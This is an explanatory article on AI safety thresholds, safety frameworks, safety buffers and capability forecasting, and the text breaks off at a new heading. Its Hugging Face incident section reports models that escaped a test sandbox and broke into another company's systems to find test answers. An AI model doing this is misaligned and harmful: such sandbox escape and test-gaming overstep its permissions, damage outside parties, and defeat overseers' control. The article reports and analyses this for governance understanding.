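# When a training run unexpectedly crosses a safety threshold

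## Safety thresholds, training stages and safety frameworks

A safety threshold is a level of dangerous ability, or of a measured proxy for it, at which a rule requires stronger safeguards on an AI model or forbids further work on it. Developers set thresholds in their published policies, and some laws also contain them. A developer can discover during training that its model has already crossed one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that this might have happened with Astra, a model it was still developing. Tests over the previous few days had shown a marked advance in coding and cyberattack skills. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the most serious level in its policy. That policy requires safeguards on a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused the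 parts of its own work on Astra that did not yet meet the security standard it now wanted.

After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra's abilities may not have changed between the two announcements. A *crossing* occurs when a model gains the ability or reaches the measured quantity that a threshold describes, which can happen well before anyone knows about it. How long it goes unnoticed depends largely on how developers build models and when they test them.

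### How developers build and test a model

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large amount of text and computer code. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor because the better a program can predict a text, the less space it needs to store it. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions or finish tasks. A tester who asks it to break into a computer network may therefore see very little hacking ability, however much the model has learned about the subject.

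Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that connects a model to tools, lets it apply what it knows. RL takes place in its own runs, which a developer can stop separately. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that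 it did so for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

Testing for dangerous abilities depends on elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power when the model is used. A careless test gives a capable model a low score. Serious tests are also too slow to run every night of a training run. For biological weapons, for example, a developer may run an "uplift trial", which compares two groups of people without special training as they attempt parts of a task, one group with the model's help and the other without it.

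After some testing, the developer's staff usually start using the model, often as an agent that writes code and runs experiments inside the company. The last stage is release to customers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies usually called for dangerous-capability tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, but three didn't specify how often to test. Testing at all these times still leaves gaps. A model keeps learning between tests, so a dangerous skill can appear the day after a clean result. A test in the middle of training also examines a model that hasn't had its later RL and may lack the tools that customers will attach to it. If the thorough tests wait until release is near, staff may already have worked with the model for weeks.

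That last gap mattered less when the main danger was what customers might do. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, in the areas its policy covered, its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. But a model that can break out of a test environment is a hazard while it is still in training. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use and its frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. It has since moved its checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

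### What the thresholds measure

Computing power is the simplest quantity to set a threshold on. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) per token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The developer can calculate this before the run begins, and so would cross the threshold by accident only through bad bookkeeping or a change of plan.

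The measure's weakness is that a fixed number of operations corresponds to more ability over time, as better methods get more out of the same computing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the objection that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency rather than more computing.

Pretraining loss comes a step closer to the model itself. It measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token and average the results:

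loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.3 and "chocolate" 0.05. The three terms are 2.30, 1.20 and 3.00, and the loss is about 2.17. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 8.7 in this example. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

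Limits on loss are so far only proposals. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, which is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on computer code, which is more predictable than conversation.

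Tracking loss is practical for developers worried about unnoticed crossings because they can measure it on the raw model, before RL and without elicitation. Kaplan notes that researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what RL adds later. Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer stretch of OpenAI's figures, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. That comparison is rough because, between the two models, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the sample of test data was small. Still, a developer that tracked only loss over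 those years would have missed most of what its models learned to do.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to guess, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

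The most important thresholds in company policies are based on what a model can do when tested. The dangers METR found most often in these policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all three, grouping chemical weapons with biological ones, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each.

| Area | High | Critical |
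|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
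| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. For a Critical model, the requirements apply throughout development, and under the 2025 text the company must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

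These definitions describe effects in the world, which no test measures directly. A developer must judge from test scores, trials with volunteers and expert opinion whether a model would give "meaningful" help to a would-be poisoner. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Developers also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while the Anthropic policy that METR examined used the online resources of 2023, a slightly harder standard for a model to beat. METR noted that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft defended verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. But two honest people can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has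 crossed a verbal threshold, whereas they would be unlikely to disagree about a count of operations.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document that sets out a developer's capability thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind later issued its Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

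Safety frameworks differ more than their shared name suggests. Only nine of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed had capability thresholds. Seven contained conditions for halting development, the provision most relevant to a threshold crossed during a training run. Cohere's framework dealt largely with risks to its business customers.

Companies also rewrite these documents, sometimes thoroughly. Anthropic's original policy paired each level of capability with the protections it would require. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, devotes much of its space to published "Risk Reports", with rules for outside review, and to a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Anthropic had issued version 3.2 only in late April.

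Safety frameworks began as voluntary company promises, and governments have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws based on these frameworks. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade publication CPO Magazine also lists Illinois among the states that require developers to adopt a framework. These laws also require developers to report certain incidents.

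As a result, a developer can end up with more than one framework. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models under the EU Act. That framework depends on the Act's computing thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework does not. An OpenAI model could therefore cross the EU threshold when its training passes 10^25 operations and cross a Preparedness threshold months later, or never.

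### Why developers set thresholds in advance

OpenAI says it wrote its framework well before any model came near the dangerous levels so that it could recognize progress and have a plan for responding. It needs to plan early because safeguards take time to build. The High level for AI self-improvement is partly a warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI intends to have made much of the investment in security and safety research that the Critical level will require. The work can take a long time even for a company with a framework. On August 18, eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still waiting for environments that met the new security standard.

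A company that has spent months and a great deal of money on a training run, with competitors close behind, is also in a poor position to decide for the first time how much danger is too much. It will be inclined to set the threshold just above whatever it has built. A threshold published two years earlier is harder to move quietly, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it, but the company can usually amend its own framework. GovAI judged, in response to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, that honesty about a company's constraints is, on balance, better than commitments the company would not follow in practice. That view is reasonable, but it implies that a voluntary threshold holds only as long as the company is willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it.

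Setting a threshold early also means guessing which abilities to worry about. Pachocki admits not knowing what will emerge in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and adds that developers may not be testing for it today. An advantage of a limit on loss is that nobody has to identify the dangerous ability beforehand. But someone still has to choose the number, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

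## What it means to cross a threshold

### Ability, evidence and determination

Usually, the model first gains the ability, then evidence of it appears in tests or in use, and finally the developer makes a *determination*, a formal decision to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Weeks or months can pass between stages. The determination has a definite date, but a developer that tests at intervals can rarely say when the model gained the ability.

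OpenAI uses automated tests as the first step in deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the safety threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. A high score alone doesn't settle the question, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were and whatever else the company knows.

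Even in hindsight, a crossing can be hard to date. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026 had already crossed it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic made its determination on November 10, so the delay may have been almost four months, or there may have been none.

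Some thresholds can be confirmed only after a delay. The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement counts only once it has lasted several months, so months of very fast progress will have happened before anyone can confirm it. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The company also lists a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which testers could in principle recognize sooner.

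### When a crossing is a breach

Most safety frameworks attach duties to a dangerous model rather than forbidding a developer to build one, so the developer breaches the framework only by neglecting those duties. Under its policy in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or store a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was to reduce the risk with interim measures. The older versions of the policy also included a commitment to pause development, according to GovAI's analysis of the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's rule for Critical models works the same way, in that a company that discovers a Critical model and halts work on it has followed the rule.

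A ceiling, by contrast, is a limit that the parties promise not to pass, so crossing it is itself a breach. Pachocki's suggested "common limits" on pretraining loss would be ceilings. Suppose several companies agreed to keep their models above a log-perplexity of 0.70, and one of them planned a run to finish at 0.72 but ended at 0.69 because a new method worked better than expected. That company would have broken the agreement as soon as the loss fell below 0.70, no matter how careful its staff were or how strong its safeguards. An unintended crossing of this kind is an *overshoot*. If 0.70 were only a trigger for safeguards, the company would have complied with the agreement as long as it responded properly.

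The type of threshold affects what a developer has to lose by being honest. Reporting a crossing under a safety framework commits the company to safeguards that take time and money, while reporting that a run exceeded a limit set by an agreement means admitting that the company broke the agreement.

It isn't always obvious when a duty begins. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards when a model under development "reaches" the Critical level. If that is taken literally, OpenAI could break its own rule without knowing it, since the model may reach that level weeks before a test reveals it. If the duty begins only when the developer determines that the model has reached the level, the developer can't breach it through ignorance, but can delay the duty by delaying the determination. OpenAI partly deals with this by promising to start work on safeguards, though not to have them in place, once a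 model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a determination.

People can agree that a model has crossed a threshold and still disagree about whether the developer breached its safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, describes a dispute from that February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cyberattack skills. Critics said OpenAI had left out the required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to protect against a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only to models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it said this model had not shown. The framework includes the autonomy condition in its description of the risk, but not in the accompanying list of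 safeguards, which requires protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use. The critics' reading fits the list better, although OpenAI's fits the stated reason for the safeguards.

### Proof, rule-out and expectation

Developers must also decide how much evidence they need before they act. A developer that waits for proof that the model has the ability would never apply unnecessary safeguards, but it would treat every uncertain case as safe, and the proof might come from a slow trial or an actual attack. Under a *rule-out standard*, the developer applies safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a crossing. It can also act even earlier if it expects future models to cross the threshold.

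Anthropic applied the rule-out standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", and it had released all its earlier models under the baseline, ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, added stronger defenses against theft of the model and against users seeking extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic wrote that it therefore could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Although it had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, Anthropic released it under that level, after ruling out the need for anything stronger.

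Anthropic's policy required the higher standard for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Once Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it had to apply ASL-3 or hold the model back. Anthropic nevertheless called the decision to apply ASL-3 proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. If later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could loosen the protections.

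Anthropic could do this because it was already building its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. Security alone involved more than 100 controls, too many to put in place in the days after a surprising test result. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard somewhat easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard covered. OpenAI had much less ready when it applied the same rule-out standard to Astra in August 2026.

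Ruling out a crossing becomes harder as models improve. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and information from Anthropic.

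Anthropic had run into the same problem in February 2026 with a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. A rule-out standard tends to make a safeguard routine in this way once no new model can be shown to fall below the threshold.

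Outsiders may also not accept a developer's conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied in part on a survey about how people used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

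In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

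There are two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the researchers' productivity does not count by itself. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording was ambiguous.

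Under the policy, Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling for the threshold to be crossed. Much of the evidence about research speed arrives late, because benchmark trends can show that progress has sped up only after the faster research is done. Anthropic's own record supports acting on forecasts. The first version of its prospectus, filed on October 26, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened.

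The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Outsiders can dispute a test score and sometimes repeat the test, but here they have only the company's word, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. OpenAI's framework also uses forecasts, requiring extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

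### Safety buffers

The disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July was about a difference in research speed too small to measure. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

A *safety buffer* is the gap between the result that triggers action and the level that the developer considers dangerous. Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 tasks and considers a model dangerous if its true success rate reaches 50%. The true rate is the share the model would solve of a very large number of similar tasks. Its score on any particular 100 tasks also depends partly on luck. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true rate of 50% has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, so it will usually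 score between 40 and 60.

With the alarm at 50, the developer misses that model whenever it scores 49 or less, which happens 46% of the time. An alarm at 40 catches it about 98% of the time. The lower alarm rarely goes off for models well below the danger level. For example, a model with a true rate of 30% scores 40 or more only about 2% of the time. The table gives the chance that a model sets off each alarm.

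| True success rate | Alarm at 50 | Alarm at 40 | Alarm at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 2% | 54% |
| 40% | 3% | 54% | 99% |
| 50% | 54% | 98% | over 99.9% |

This ten-task buffer protects against bad luck on the day of the test, but not against the model improving before the next one. Suppose the model's true rate is 40% today and training adds ten points before the developer tests again. With the alarm at 40, the model has a 46% chance of passing today's test and then reaching the danger level undetected. An alarm at 30 would almost certainly catch it, but would also stop more than half of the models whose true rate is 30%, some of which may never get near 50%.

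Adding tasks to the test reduces the effect of luck on the score. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5, and an alarm at 45% catches a dangerous model about as reliably as an alarm at 40% did before. To account for the model improving between tests, the developer needs more frequent tests, a wider buffer or a good forecast of how fast the model will improve, because more tasks don't help with that.

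Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to hold as training grew. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and thought the risk was small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. Better tests reduce one source of error, but the longer interval leaves roughly twice as much growth for the buffer to cover.

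Faster research also uses up a safety buffer sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If that pace applied to a dangerous skill, a buffer designed for six months of growth at the earlier pace would last about three months.

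These figures assume that testers bring out everything the model can do. If weak prompting hides a fifth of a model's successes, a model with a true rate of 50% performs like a 40% model, and the alarm at 40 catches it only 54% of the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of several models with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was not involved.

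According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant that was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what its models had been doing. The company connected their activity to Hugging Face the next day and made its involvement public on July 21.

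The break-in did not improve the models' scores on the test, so a developer that only compared scores with an indicative threshold would have missed the strongest evidence of what these models could do.

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, with no human help, previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". These flaws must be "of all severity levels". The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

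Several outside experts thought the unreleased model already fitted this description. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, reached the same view from "a plain reading" of the definition, noting that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

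Johnson also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because the flaws that the models exploited may not have covered "all severity levels". A skeptic could ask for a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. Taken literally, though, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, which OpenAI can hardly have intended. A better objection is that the definition requires "many" critical systems, while the models broke into only OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's, and used a few accounts on other services.

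The alternative about new attack strategies avoids both problems because it mentions neither severity nor the number of systems. OpenAI's own statements provide much of the evidence needed to meet it. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems. It later described the models' conduct as dangerous actions that no human had directed. The test instructed the models to look for ways to exploit software, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. The framework lists attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure among the risks of a Critical model, and these also happened in July.

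Many copies of the models shared what they found, and OpenAI said this took them well beyond what a single agent could have done. Their combined work is still relevant to the threshold, because anyone with access to a model can run many copies of it, and OpenAI designs its tests to estimate the most an attacker could get out of a model. On the published evidence, the experts' case is strong under the wording on new strategies and weaker under the wording on zero-days.

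OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On July 28, the company said it would review the matter under the Preparedness Framework with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee once its investigation was complete. In its August 26 summary of the findings, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but did not say whether the research model was Critical. Six days later, it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, so the model behind most of the July intrusion had never received that designation.

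The July model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company's promise to test models mainly covers those it plans to deploy, internally or externally. This is a weak reason for leaving the question open, because the requirements for Critical models apply during development regardless of release plans. OpenAI acted on Astra on August 7 because it could not rule out a crossing, and it is hard to see how it could have ruled one out for the July model.

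OpenAI did much of what a Critical determination would have required, but it did so in response to a security incident. It deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted researchers' access to it and delayed its frontier RL runs. Whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold affects how people judge OpenAI's conduct before July 19, when it was testing the model with reduced safeguards. If the model was already Critical, the framework required stronger protection throughout that time.

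## How far new capabilities can be predicted before and during training

If developers could forecast a model's abilities before training it, they could have safeguards ready by the time the model crossed a threshold. They can forecast pretraining loss well, but they are much worse at forecasting what the finished model will be able to do, especially on long tasks such as breaking into a company's network.

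### The emergence debate

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores can't predict such an ability, because those scores are all close to random guessing. On one arithmetic test, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump on the same test, but only at about 10^23 operations. The amount of training computation at which one company's models gained the skill was therefore only a rough guide to when another company's would.

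Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model picks the right multiple-choice option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. They also gave many more problems to small models that had scored zero on a shorter test, and the models got a few right, more often than chance would explain.

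Suppose a task takes ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the task is then p^10. If p rises from 80% to 95%, which would look like ordinary progress on a chart, the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 60%. For longer tasks, the chance of finishing stays near zero until p is higher, then rises more steeply.

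| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

This explains the jumps, but they can still be dangerous. Partial credit is a fair way to study learning, but many dangers depend on a model completing a whole task, and developers write their capability thresholds accordingly. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, for instance, includes automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for a threshold like that, so a sudden rise in the score reflects a real jump in the relevant capability.

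Tracking accuracy per step and multiplying it across the steps of a task would help a developer predict success, but small errors in the per-step forecast compound. Even a good forecast of 90% accuracy per step, give or take five points, implies a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 60% on a ten-step task.

Real steps aren't independent either, and a capable agent can notice a mistake and try again. If the model in the example can retry each failed step once, 80% accuracy per attempt becomes 96% per step, and success on the whole task rises from 11% to 66%. A model that learns to check its own work could therefore become much more dangerous without becoming more accurate per attempt, and a forecaster who measured only that accuracy would miss the change.

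### Forecasts from smaller models, loss and fine-tuning

The best-known successful forecast concerned GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is the computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, even though none of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing.

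OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It registered its predictions before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also requires small models to solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. New dangerous abilities are likely to involve problems that small models never solve. The report also describes a reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, on which performance had fallen as models got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

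In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, across a tenfold increase in training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the score on the whole set and 18 points for individual tasks, whose errors partly cancel out when averaged. A safety threshold usually concerns one kind of ability, so the 18-point figure is more relevant. In the previous section's example, an 18-point underestimate would put the model eight points past the danger level, despite the ten-point safety buffer.

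Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a developer must also predict how training changes the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the likeliest wrong option 8%. After more training, the figures are 15% and 18%. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model now chooses the wrong option.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for the level of loss at which abilities appear. They trained models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On several tests, including school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guesswork until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The same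 pattern appeared with smoother scoring rules, which is evidence that harsh scoring doesn't explain every jump. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they found it by training models past it, which a developer approaching a new level of loss hasn't yet done.

Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples of a task, can provide earlier warning of new capabilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues took small models that could only guess at a task and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of task data. Fine-tuning allowed smaller models to begin succeeding at the task, and more data lowered the required size further. The researchers used this pattern to estimate when models without fine-tuning would acquire the skill. On four standard tests, they could sometimes accurately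 predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

A developer could use this method before a large run, but even a fourfold lead is short. The developer would also need worked examples of the task it was worried about. These are easy to get for school mathematics, but for biological weapons the developer would have to write a training set and then guard it as closely as the model.

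Some of the good results depend on favorable conditions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that, in existing data, test scores followed a predictable trend with loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

All of this work concerns pretraining, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (RL). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how scores rise during RL, which used more than 400,000 processor-hours in total. With a stable training method, scores followed an S-shaped curve, and a curve fitted to the early part of a run could predict the rest. This worked for a run of 100,000 processor-hours. Such predictions could help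 a developer decide in the middle of a run when to test next. But they cover only performance on problems like those in the training set, not other abilities the model gains along the way, such as finding security flaws while it learns to fix bugs.

Trends across many companies' models can also help predict capabilities. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. In this test, models repair faults in real software. The best model released by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored about 81%. That is a respectable forecast for a popular test on which many models already had middling scores. The forecasters predicted only 54% for agents with little elicitation, so they expected scores to depend heavily on how well people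 used the models.

### Pretraining loss and measured ability

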